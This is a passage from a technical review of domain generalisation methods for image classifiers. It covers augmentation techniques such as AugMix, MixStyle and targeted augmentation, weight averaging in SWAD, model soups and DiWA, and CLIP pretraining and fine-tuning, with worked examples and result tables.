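Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of its training images without changing their labels. This assumes that the alterations do not affect the correct labels. Flipping photos of dogs from left to right, for example, trains the network to ignore which way a dog is facing. The same flip would be a mistake for handwritten letters, because it turns a b into a d.

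CORAL and DANN use the training domains to determine what a network should ignore, whereas with augmentation a person usually decides. In the earlier dog example, someone who knows that the background should not matter can cut out every animal and paste it onto a random background. The background rule is then right only half the time, so ordinary training favours shape. Pasting creates combinations missing from the original data, so it works even if every training dog is in water and every cat is on grass, a case where no sample weights can help.

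### AugMix

Networks trained on one kind of image distortion often memorise it and remain vulnerable to others. Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, therefore made the distortions as varied as possible. Their method alters each training image as follows:

1. Build three chains of one to three random operations, such as rotating the image or reducing its number of colour levels.
2. Apply each chain to the original image, and average the three results pixel by pixel with random weights.
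3. Average the outcome with the original image, again with a random weight.
4. Repeat the process to make a second altered copy.

A long chain of operations can make an image unrecognisable, and the averaging limits this damage. Let p be the predicted class probabilities for the original, and p₁ and p₂ those for the two copies. The loss is

ℓ(p, y) + λ · JS(p; p₁; p₂),

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average distance of the three predictions from their mean M:

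JS = ⅓ [KL(p‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)].

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.6 for each copy, with "cat" as the only alternative, the mean is 0.7 and JS is 0.054. If all three predictions agree, JS is zero. The label appears only in the loss on the original image, so the copies affect training only through this consistency term.

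The main test was ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet test images, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Its usual score, the mean corruption error, is the average of 15 ratios, each dividing the network's total error on one corruption by that of AlexNet, an older network. A network that scores 100% makes about as many errors as AlexNet. To keep the test fair, Hendrycks and colleagues left out augmentation operations that overlap with the corruptions, such as brightness and contrast changes.

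AugMix reduced a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 80.6% to 68.4%, and its error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. Corruption error fell for every type of corruption, least for brightness (7 points) and most for contrast (21 points). Adding training images repainted in other styles reduced the mean corruption error further, to 64.9%, but raised the error on clean images to 25.2%.

An ablation on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same corruptions to much smaller images, separates the parts of the method:

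| Training | Error |
|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% |
| One random chain per image | 17.0% |
| One random chain, with the consistency loss | 14.7% |
| Mixed chains | 13.1% |
| Mixed chains, with the consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2% |

Random chains alone gave almost two thirds of the improvement. However, combining AugMix with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, raised the error to 13.3%. Some alterations also make the label wrong. For example, changing a bird's colours can make it look like another species.

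### MixStyle

MixStyle alters the features inside the network instead of the pixels. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, start from the observation that simple statistics of a network's early features capture much of an image's style, such as its colours and textures. These features form channels, each of which is a grid of numbers covering the image. For a channel x with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), and the same channel x̃ from another image, MixStyle calculates

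γ = λσ(x) + (1 − λ)σ(x̃),

β = λμ(x) + (1 − λ)μ(x̃),

MixStyle(x) = γ · (x − μ(x))/σ(x) + β.

Suppose a channel has the values 2, 2, 6 and 6, so its mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 2. In the other image, the channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. With λ = 0.75, the mixed standard deviation is γ = 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 and the mixed mean is β = 3 + 2.5 = 5.5. Normalising the original values gives −1, −1, 1 and 1, so the new values are 3, 3, 8 and 8. The mean and standard deviation have moved towards those of the other image, but the high and low values stay in the same places, which preserves the content, and the label does not change.

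The second image comes from another domain if domain labels are available, and otherwise from anywhere in the batch. Zhou and colleagues draw λ from a beta distribution that puts about four fifths of the values within 0.1 of either 0 or 1, so most altered images keep nearly all of their own style or take on nearly all of the other image's. They apply the method in half the training steps, on average, and never at test time.

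The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on each hidden domain of PACS, in per cent.

| Hidden domain | Plain training | MixStyle without domain labels | MixStyle with domain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art paintings | 77.0 | 82.3 | 84.1 |
| Cartoons | 75.9 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Photos | 96.0 | 96.3 | 96.1 |
| Sketches | 69.2 | 73.8 | 75.9 |
| Average | 79.5 | 82.8 | 83.7 |

MixStyle helped most on art and sketches, and hardly at all on photos, where accuracy was already high. With domain labels, its average gain was 4.2 points, close to StableNet's 4.8-point gain on PACS in a separate experiment.

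Mixing feature statistics after the first three of the network's four blocks gave the 82.8% in the table, but also mixing them after the fourth reduced accuracy to 75.6%, below plain training. The last block's features mainly represent the class, so mixing their statistics trains the network to ignore some of what identifies the object.

Mixup blends images, CutMix swaps patches between them, and Cutout blanks out patches. All three were designed for ordinary test data, and all scored below plain training on PACS. Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem with erasing random rectangles, a common technique for matching photos of the same person across cameras. When they trained a ResNet-50 on one dataset and tested it on another, erasing lowered its ranking score from 19.3 to 14.3, while MixStyle without domain labels raised it to 23.8.

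### Gains that do not carry over

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested whether augmentation helps with several natural distribution shifts. They built ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 images of paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. They also collected Google Street View pictures of shop fronts, then trained networks on the North American pictures and tested them on the French ones.

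Besides AugMix, they tried style transfer, which repaints the training images in the styles of artworks. They also introduced DeepAugment, which passes each image through a second network whose weights and internal signals they randomly distort. The table gives error rates as percentages.

| Training | ImageNet photos, same 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Shop fronts, North America | Shop fronts, France |
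|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.9 | 63.9 | 27.2 | 56.7 |
| Style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 29.9 | 59.3 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 26.6 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 30.5 | 59.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | – | – |

On ImageNet-R, combining DeepAugment and AugMix cut the error by 10.7 percentage points, with almost no change on ordinary photos. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this as evidence against Taori and colleagues' earlier claim that such methods do not help with natural shifts. The same methods also helped on real blurry photos. ResNet-152, a larger network, had an error of 58.7% on ImageNet-R, about the same as ResNet-50 with AugMix.

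On French shop fronts, AugMix reduced the error by only 1.3 points, and the other two methods increased it. This is probably because these augmentations mostly change textures and fine detail, whereas French shops differ in architecture and design. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest this explanation, but add that the augmentations may not have been varied enough.

A similar limit appeared with clothing photos that differed in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the garment was hidden. AugMix raised the average score on the shifted photos from 55.1 to 57.3, but it also raised the score on unshifted photos from 77.6 to 80.4, so the gap did not shrink. Success on ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R is therefore good evidence that a method handles changes in texture and image quality, but weak evidence that it handles changes in place or viewpoint.

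### Targeted augmentation

If the benefit depends on the shift, it makes sense to design the augmentation for the shift. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, divide the features of an image into four kinds. In pictures from camera traps, they are roughly these:

| | Helps to predict the label in new domains | Does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Similar in every domain | The animal's appearance | The direction it faces |
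| Varies between domains | Habitat, such as savanna or forest | The particular trees in view |

Generic augmentation, such as flipping, randomises only features that are unrelated to both the domain and the label. Methods that aim for complete domain invariance randomise every feature that varies with the domain, including the habitat, which can help to identify a blurred or half-hidden animal. Targeted augmentation randomises only the features that vary with the domain but are unrelated to the label.

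Gao and colleagues analyse this in a linear regression with unlimited images from each training domain. Let D be the number of training domains, p the number of features that vary between domains, and C the extra error of a model that ignores all p features, compared with the best possible model. If D is smaller than p, the expected extra error without augmentation is at least

C · (1 − D/p).

With 50 domains and 500 such features, this is 90% of C. More images per camera would not help, because the model can still recognise each camera from its particular trees and use them to infer the habitat. Generic augmentation has the same limit. With complete invariance, the extra error is C however many domains there are. With targeted augmentation, only the useful features in the bottom row still affect the extra error, which shrinks roughly in proportion to (log D)/D once there are enough domains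 for those features.

The proof assumes that new domains come from the same population as the training domains, so it applies better to a new camera in a familiar kind of habitat than to one on an unfamiliar continent.

For the experiments, Gao and colleagues used two datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice:

- iWildCam has pictures from 243 training cameras. The augmentation cuts out the animal and pastes it onto a background from a camera that has also recorded the same species, which roughly preserves the habitat.
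- Camelyon17 has images of tissue from three training hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. The augmentation randomly changes the colour of the tissue stain, which differs between hospitals, but leaves the shapes of the cells alone.

The scores below are percentages for cameras or hospitals not seen in training. The iWildCam scores are macro F1, which combines missed animals and false alarms and counts every species equally, and the Camelyon17 scores are accuracies. RandAugment applies random combinations of standard image operations.

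| Method | iWildCam | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 65.2 |
| IRM | 27.8 | 62.4 |
| CORAL | 30.3 | 62.3 |
| RandAugment | 33.3 | 75.3 |
| Targeted augmentation | 36.5 | 90.5 |

The gain of 25 points on tumour images is far larger than any gain from IRM or CORAL. On iWildCam, targeted augmentation also gave effective robustness, while generic augmentations only moved networks along the usual line relating source and target performance.

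Pasting animals onto backgrounds from any camera gave a score of 34.7 on iWildCam. Most of the improvement therefore came from varying the background, and preserving the habitat added another 1.8 points. In a third test, on birdsong recordings, the score was 27.8 without augmentation. Pasting calls into recordings from any region raised it to 33.7, and using only recordings from the same region raised it to 37.8.

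The comparison partly reflects a difference in prior knowledge. Gao and colleagues knew in advance that stain colour was irrelevant, whereas IRM and CORAL have to use domain labels to infer what varies. Pasting also requires an outline of every animal. For a problem where nobody knows which features are misleading, these results show how much knowing them would help, but not how to identify them.

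The gains were smaller for CLIP, a network pretrained on a very large set of images and captions. Targeted augmentation during fine-tuning raised its score from 43.5 to 45.5 on iWildCam and from 96.0 to 97.1 on Camelyon17.

### Images from diffusion models

Diffusion models can vary images without anyone having to program each change. They learn to turn random noise into an image in many small steps, usually guided by a text description. In *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain that most diffusion-based augmentation methods start from a real image, add noise for a fraction s of the steps, then use the model to remove it. A small s gives a near copy of the original image. Increasing s adds variety but also raises the risk that the image no longer matches its label.

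Generative models are attractive for domain generalisation because they can create images in new styles without any images from the target domain. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of methods that label every pixel of an image, describes two systems, DGInStyle and CLOUDS, which use diffusion models to add photorealistic images to synthetic training data. But *IELDG* (2025) warns that generated images may contain malformed objects or content that does not match the intended labels, which can harm generalisation.

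*Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) guides an image generator with augmented versions of real training images. This keeps the generated images close to the real data, and the generator needs no further training. In tasks with only a few examples per class, the paper reports up to 10% higher accuracy than diffusion methods that need further training. These tasks test learning from little data, so the gain may not carry over to a new domain.

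A more basic objection is that the generator may already have trained on images like the target. *Effective Data Augmentation With Diffusion Models* (2023) points out that a test with only a few real images per class is misleading if the generator passes on what it learned from thousands more, because the improvement may come from this hidden data instead of the augmentation method. The paper tries two remedies, the first of which retrains the generator so that it can no longer produce the tested classes from their names. This is a strong defence but takes a lot of computation, so the paper also proposes a less demanding one that works through the data and leaves the generator's weights unchanged.

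Evidence from unfamiliar domains strengthens the objection. *Free-Lunch Augmentation by Revisiting Diffusion-Based Data Generation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (2026) compares image flips with three diffusion models on feature similarity. Flips scored about the same in source and target domains, but the diffusion models scored much lower in the target domains. The paper hypothesises that a generator cannot separate noise from useful detail in unfamiliar images, so its output reflects its pretraining instead. Li and colleagues also note that Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, often fails on specialised subjects such as a particular bird species or a type of white blood cell. Further training on real examples can help, but in domain generalisation no examples from the target domain are available.

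Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) partly answer the objection in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*. They generated 4,096 images in 512 styles, such as pixel art, from prompts that named no classes. The images train CLIP to represent style separately from class, so they are not extra labelled examples of the test classes. They could still show the test's styles, though. To approximate testing on unseen domains, Son and colleagues also tried to make CLIP forget the domains of DomainNet before fine-tuning. But this removed knowledge only from CLIP, and images from the generator, Stable Diffusion 3, could reintroduce similar styles.

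How much this matters depends on the purpose. Someone who needs an accurate classifier can use whatever the generator has learned. To show that the augmentation itself improves generalisation, researchers would also have to compare a network trained with it to one trained directly on similar images from the generator's training data.

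## Averaging the weights of trained networks

Weight averaging combines several trained copies of a network into one network of the same size by taking the mean of each parameter. The weights here are the network's parameters, not sample weights like StableNet's. Unlike augmentation, the method does not alter the training images or require guessing how the target domain will differ.

### Why a shared starting point matters

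A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so the average of two good networks can be useless. Suppose two tiny networks each compute |x| with two hidden units, but with the units in opposite order:

- Network A computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|.
- Network B computes max(0, −x) + max(0, x) = |x|.

The first unit multiplies x by 1 in A and by −1 in B, and the second does the reverse. Both averaged weights are 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every x. Networks that start from different random parameters usually arrange their units differently, so averaging their weights combines units with unrelated functions.

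Suppose two people fine-tune network A separately. One ends with multipliers of 1.1 and −0.9, and the other with 0.9 and −1.1. Averaging the multipliers gives 1 and −1, so the averaged network computes |x| exactly and is better than either.

On hard tasks, networks must share more than their random starting parameters for averaging to work. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments in which Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of networks on ImageNet from the same random parameters, but with the images in a different order. The averaged networks did no better than guessing. When the pairs also shared the first part of their training, averaging did not reduce accuracy. Neyshabur and colleagues found that two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained network can also be averaged without losing accuracy. Such networks usually stay in one region of low loss,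 so the loss remains low along the straight line between them.

Fine-tuning can still leave that region. Wortsman and colleagues found that averages often failed when the learning rate was high.

### Averaging along one training run

The copies can come from a single run. Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, built on stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which usually averages fewer than ten snapshots from late in training. SWAD averages the parameters after every training step, and uses the loss on held-out source images to decide when to start and stop:

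1. Start at the first measurement of the validation loss that is no higher than the next two.
2. Stop at the first of six measurements in a row that all exceed the starting loss by more than 30% (20% on VLCS).
3. Average the parameters from all the steps in between.

Suppose the measurements are 0.50, 0.42, 0.35, 0.37, 0.36, 0.43, 0.47, 0.48, 0.50, 0.49, 0.52 and 0.53. Averaging starts at 0.35, which sets the limit at 0.455, and stops at 0.47.

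Cha and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together on PACS and VLCS. SWA had an average target accuracy of 81.6%. Averaging the weights from every step over a fixed period gave 81.7%, and the start and stop rule with a snapshot every 100 steps gave 82.2%. Using both changes gave 83.0%.

Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, do without the rule. They start soon after training begins, at step t₀, and keep a simple moving average,

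θ̄ₜ = (θₜ₀ + … + θₜ) / (t − t₀ + 1).

They measure validation accuracy on this averaged network and keep the version that scores highest. This makes choosing when to stop more reliable, because an ordinary network's accuracy on the target can fluctuate during training while its validation accuracy barely moves. The table shows the rank correlation between the two accuracies during training on Terra Incognita, where 1 means they rise and fall together.

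| Hidden location | Ordinary network | Moving average |
|---|---|---|
| L100 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| L38 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| L43 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| L46 | 0.03 | 0.52 |

Validation accuracy remained a poor guide for choosing between separate runs. An ensemble of averages (EoA) avoids that choice by averaging the outputs of the moving-average networks from six runs. The six networks do not have to lie in the same region of low loss, because EoA averages their outputs rather than their parameters.

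### Averaging across runs

Researchers usually fine-tune many networks with different settings, keep the one with the best validation accuracy and discard the rest. A model soup averages the parameters of several of them instead. The greedy version works as follows:

1. Rank the networks by validation accuracy, and start with the best.
2. Add the next network to the average.
3. Keep it if the validation accuracy of the average does not fall, and otherwise remove it.
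4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the remaining networks.

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 72 copies of CLIP on ImageNet, and the greedy rule kept five of them. The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet and on five shifted test sets, including ImageNet-R.

| | ImageNet | Shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best network on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second-best network on ImageNet | 79.89 | 43.87 |
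| Average of all 72 | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble of all 72 (averaged outputs) | 81.19 | 50.77 |

The two best networks differed by half a point on ImageNet but by four points on the shifted sets, so picking a single network is risky. Averaging all 72 gave the best result under shift but was slightly worse than the best network on ImageNet. The greedy soup beat the best network on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. The greedy rule was also applied to 58 copies of ViT-G, a much larger vision transformer, and kept 14. Their average scored 90.94% on ImageNet and 85.02% on the shifted sets, compared with 90.72% and 84.38% for the network with the best validation accuracy.

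*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to domain generalisation. Its method, DiWA, fine-tunes 20 networks from one starting point with different learning rates, augmentations and other settings. It then averages the weights of all 20 networks, or of a subset chosen with the greedy rule. The settings may vary only mildly, and the final layers must also start from the same values. When Ramé and colleagues broke either condition, the averaged network could perform worse than the individual networks.

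### The case for flat minima

Cha and colleagues attribute SWAD's success to flat minima, regions where the loss stays low when the parameters change a little. Suppose the training loss is 100θ² around a sharp minimum and θ² around a flat one. If the minimum shifts by 0.1 in the target domain, the loss at the old solution rises to 1 in the sharp case but only to 0.01 in the flat case.

Their theorem bounds the target loss by the sum of three terms:

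- the highest training loss within a distance γ of the solution,
- a measure of how far the target distribution is from the source distributions,
- a term for the limited amount of data.

A flat minimum keeps the first term small. In measurements on PACS, SWAD's solutions were flatter than those of ERM and SWA, on both the source domains and the hidden one. ERM's solutions lay near the edge of a flat region, while the averaged weights lay near its centre.

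However, flatness has no effect on the second term. As Ramé and colleagues point out, under the theorem the benefit from flatness is therefore the same whether the shift is large or absent, so the theorem does not explain why averaging helps under a shift in particular.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) tests the role of flatness more directly, because it trains a network to have a low loss throughout a small neighbourhood of its weights. On Office-Home, Ramé and colleagues found that SAM's solutions were at least about as flat as those of a moving average, but less accurate on the target domain. Cha and colleagues had found SWAD flatter than SAM on PACS using a different measure, so that comparison alone is inconclusive. But combining SAM with a moving average gave flatter solutions than the moving average alone and lower target accuracy, so flatness cannot fully explain why averaging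 helps.

Similarly, Cha and colleagues found that adding SAM to SWAD reduced average accuracy over five datasets from 66.9% to 65.5%. They suggest that SAM makes the averaged parameters less diverse, which fits the second explanation better than their own.

### The case for lower variance

The second explanation treats weight averaging as a way to approximate an ensemble with less computation. An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks. If the networks' parameters are close together, the output changes almost linearly with the parameters between them. The linear effects of the deviations from the mean parameters cancel, so the averaged network gives nearly the same output as the ensemble. The remaining difference is proportional to the square of the distance between the networks.

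For M networks and squared error, Ramé and colleagues use this to derive

expected target error = bias² + var/M + (1 − 1/M)·cov + O(Δ²),

where the first three terms are averages over target examples:

- The bias is the difference between the label and the mean prediction over all possible training runs.
- The variance, var, measures how much the predictions differ from run to run.
- The covariance, cov, measures how far two of the averaged networks make the same deviations from the mean prediction.
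- Δ measures how far the networks lie from their average in parameter space.

Here is an example with invented values: bias² is 0.05, var is 0.10, and Δ is small enough to ignore.

| | Covariance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| One network | – | 0.150 |
| 20 similar networks from one run | 0.09 | 0.141 |
| 20 networks from separate runs | 0.04 | 0.093 |

Averaging cannot reduce the bias, and it helps more when the networks make different mistakes. On Office-Home, the gain from averaging did grow with the diversity of the networks' errors. Separate runs produced more diverse networks than a single run. As more networks were averaged, up to 60, the average across separate runs gradually overtook the average of as many snapshots from one good run. In the CLIP experiments, averaging two networks also tended to help more when fine-tuning had moved them in less similar directions.

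Ramé and colleagues link the variance to covariate shift and the bias to concept shift. Networks that fit the same training images can give different predictions far from the training data, and averaging cancels some of these differences. It does not correct errors that all the networks share, as happened on Colored MNIST. Even with settings chosen by target accuracy, averaging the weights of 20 networks gave 10.6% accuracy in the domain where the correlation between colour and label reverses, against 21.5% for ERM and 58.5% for IRM. An ensemble of 20 networks scored 9.9%, so the failure did not come from averaging parameters instead of outputs.

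The link between these terms and the type of shift is less certain than the decomposition itself. The result on variance assumes very wide networks and training images that hardly influence one another. The result on bias assumes that the mean prediction is nearly correct on every possible training input, including rare ones. This assumption fails in the earlier dog example if every network relies on the background. Averaging the networks would then keep the shortcut, even though the shift is a covariate shift when the input is the whole image.

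The variance explanation also leaves something out, because an averaged network sometimes beats the ensemble it is supposed to approximate. With ViT-G, the greedy soup scored 85.02% on the shifted sets and a greedily chosen ensemble 84.33%. For an equal average of two networks, Wortsman and colleagues derive the approximation

loss of the soup − loss of the ensemble ≈ (V − C)/8.

C is the curvature of the soup's loss along the line between the networks, and V measures how much their outputs differ on the classes to which the soup gives substantial probability. The soup has a lower loss than the ensemble if it lies in a valley between the two networks and makes confident predictions, since C is then positive and V is small. The approximation predicted the measured differences well, except at high learning rates. The shape of the loss therefore matters after all, but a valley that curves upwards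 towards the networks favours the soup more than a flat one.

### Gains over ERM

The papers that introduced SWAD, EoA and DiWA all report results on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the average target accuracy in per cent, with each paper's ERM result for comparison. The DiWA and ERM networks in the last two rows start with a final layer trained in advance.

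| Method | Runs combined | ERM | With averaging | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 1 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 2.7 |
| Moving average | 1 | 64.0 | 66.5 | 2.5 |
| EoA | 6 | 64.0 | 68.0 | 4.0 |
| DiWA | 20 | 65.6 | 67.6 | 2.0 |
| DiWA | 60 | 65.6 | 68.0 | 2.4 |

The SWAD result is the mean of three repetitions. Cha and colleagues report a gain of 3.6 points over an older ERM result of 63.3%, but their own ERM networks scored higher than that, partly because they trained three times as long on DomainNet.

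DiWA's advantage over simpler averaging is small. In the same experiments, a moving average of the weights from a single run reached 67.1%, half a point less than DiWA with 20 runs. Without the pretrained final layer, some bad runs lowered DiWA's accuracy on Terra Incognita, where averaging all 20 networks gave 48.9% and the greedy rule gave 50.5%.

Arpit and colleagues found larger gains with stronger pretraining. A moving average added 3.9 points to a ResNeXt-50 pretrained on a billion images and 5.0 points to a larger network, RegNetY-16GF, pretrained on 3.6 billion.

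*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later re-tested SWAD using networks pretrained on images without labels, to reduce the chance that pretraining had already taught them the test classes. On NICO++, SWAD scored 80.8% and ERM 79.6% with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. With a ResNet-50, they scored 75.6% and 71.1%. SWAD had the highest average of the ten methods with both networks. This is stronger evidence for SWAD than the original results because it comes from a team that did not develop the method. The re-test did not include DiWA, model soups or EoA.

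All of these experiments date from 2021 to 2023, so they do not show whether averaging gives similar gains on the models of 2025 and 2026. The trend also differs between experiments. The gains grew with stronger pretraining in those by Arpit and colleagues, but were smaller with the more accurate transformer in the re-test.

### What averaging costs

A moving average adds little overhead to training, since it needs only one extra copy of the parameters and a simple update after each step. Arpit and colleagues report that SWAD also requires measuring the validation loss two to six times as often as usual on these datasets.

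DiWA and model soups need many complete training runs. A team that is already training 20 networks to tune the settings can average them without further training, but someone who would otherwise train one network needs about 20 times the computation. The DiWA experiments took about 20,000 GPU hours, most of them for 2,640 training runs.

At inference, SWAD, DiWA and model soups each need only as much compute as a single network, however many sets of weights were averaged, whereas EoA runs all six of its networks on every image. An ensemble's confidence also matches its accuracy more closely than a single network's does, but Wortsman and colleagues found no such improvement from averaging weights.

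## Large-scale pretraining and careful fine-tuning

Most of the networks in the earlier experiments were pretrained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs. OpenAI trained CLIP, published in 2021, on 400 million captioned images from the internet, and it lost much less accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet than earlier networks had. Fine-tuning can remove part of this advantage, so researchers developed gentler fine-tuning methods meant to preserve it. Later experiments suggested that CLIP may already have encountered the "unseen" domains in the usual tests during pretraining.

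### How CLIP learns and classifies

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) searched for images whose accompanying text contained one of 500,000 words or phrases, and kept up to 20,000 images for each word or phrase.

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each produces an embedding, a list of numbers that has the same length for images and texts. The cosine similarity of two embeddings measures how well an image and a text match: it is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Training on a batch of N pairs works as follows:

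1. Compute the embeddings of all N images and all N texts.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity sᵢⱼ of every image i with every text j.
3. For each image, treat the N texts as classes and its own caption as the correct one.
4. Do the same for each text, with the N images as classes, and average the two losses.

The loss for image i is

−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ],

where τ is a temperature that the network also learns. With batches of 32,768 pairs, the correct caption competes with 32,767 others.

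This training allows zero-shot classification, which requires no labelled examples of the task. To tell dogs from cats, CLIP compares an image with the texts "A photo of a dog." and "A photo of a cat." Suppose the similarities are 0.28 and 0.25, and 1/τ is 100, the highest value Radford and colleagues allowed. The scores are then 28 and 25, which gives "dog" a probability of 95%.

The wording affects accuracy, because a bare class name can be ambiguous (in ImageNet, "crane" can mean the bird or the machine) and captions are rarely a single word. Putting the class name into "A photo of a …" raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different phrasings added another 3.5. The best CLIP model reached 76.2%, the same as the original ResNet-50, which was trained on all the labelled images.

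### Robustness on the ImageNet variants

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on the seven natural shifts that Taori and colleagues had used to define effective robustness. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch contain artworks and sketches, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that earlier networks misclassified. ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions, and the other two sets consist of video frames. On average, a ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on these sets as on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted sets by up to 75%.

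A zero-shot model cannot have learned the quirks of ImageNet's training set, because it never trained on it. To test how much this mattered, Radford and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to CLIP's features on the ImageNet training images, leaving the features unchanged. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2 and hardly changed on the video frames, but fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. The fitted classifier lost almost all of CLIP's effective robustness, though classifiers fitted to only a few images per class kept part of it.

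Some of the zero-shot advantage came from flexible class names. ImageNet has no class "person", so researchers testing ordinary networks on video frames had to count "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver" as people. CLIP can use the word "person". Adapting the names to each dataset raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, with most of the gain coming from a few datasets.

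CLIP was also weak on specialised tasks, such as classifying satellite images or detecting tumours in lymph nodes. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models on shifts other than the natural ones.

### Language or data?

CLIP differed from earlier networks in its loss, its use of language, and the size and variety of its training data. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang and colleagues separated some of these factors by training both CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on ImageNet-Captions, a set of ImageNet images with their original captions. On most of the shifted test sets, both kinds of model fell on the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy under shift. Neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP, so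 captions alone do not explain its advantage.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that Fang and colleagues also found similar effective robustness across loss functions and architectures when the training distribution was the same. Dataset size alone is also an unlikely explanation, because *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) lists models trained on the captioned image sets YFCC-15M and CC-12M among the robust ones, and these sets are a small fraction of the size of OpenAI's.

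This leaves the content of the training data as the main cause, but does not show which part of the content matters. A wide variety of photographs might teach a network features that also work on sketches, or the training data might include many sketches.

### Training the last layer first

Ordinary fine-tuning adds a new last layer, often with random weights, to the pretrained network and then trains everything together. Early in training, the errors come largely from the new layer, but their gradients also change the pretrained features. Kumar and colleagues argued in 2021 that this can distort features that were already good.

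A tiny linear network shows how. Its only feature is

z = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂,

where x₁ measures how much a photo looks like a dog and x₂ does the same for a sketch. The prediction is v·z, which should be 1 for a dog. After pretraining, b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the feature works equally well for photos and sketches, and the ideal last layer is v = 1.

Suppose all the training images are photos. Then x₂ is always zero, so b₂ never changes. Fine-tuning adjusts v and b₁ until v·b₁ = 1. With squared loss and very small steps, v² − b₁² stays constant throughout. The table shows the outcome for three starting values of v.

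| v at the start | v at the end | b₁ at the end | Prediction for a dog photo | Prediction for a dog sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 0.35 | 1 | 2.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three networks predict perfectly on photos, so the training loss doesn't show that the first two are wrong on sketches. Their predictions for sketches are wrong because b₁ has changed to suit a poor last layer while b₂ has stayed the same.

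The remedy is LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning), which first trains only the last layer, with the pretrained network frozen, and then trains the whole network. In the example, the first stage finds v = 1, which leaves no error for the second to correct. In a deep network, the features still change in the second stage, but usually less than in ordinary fine-tuning.

The measured benefit of LP-FT over ordinary fine-tuning can be small. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024), LP-FT averaged 66.3% on five domain generalisation datasets and ordinary fine-tuning 65.5%, both starting from a CLIP model. LP-FT also cannot prevent a loss of robustness that arises in the last layer. In the logistic regression experiment, accuracy fell on four of the shifted sets even though the features did not change.

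### WiSE-FT, MIRO and CLIPood

WiSE-FT, which Wortsman and colleagues proposed in 2022, lets fine-tuning run its course and then moves the network part of the way back:

θ = (1 − α)·θ_zero-shot + α·θ_fine-tuned.

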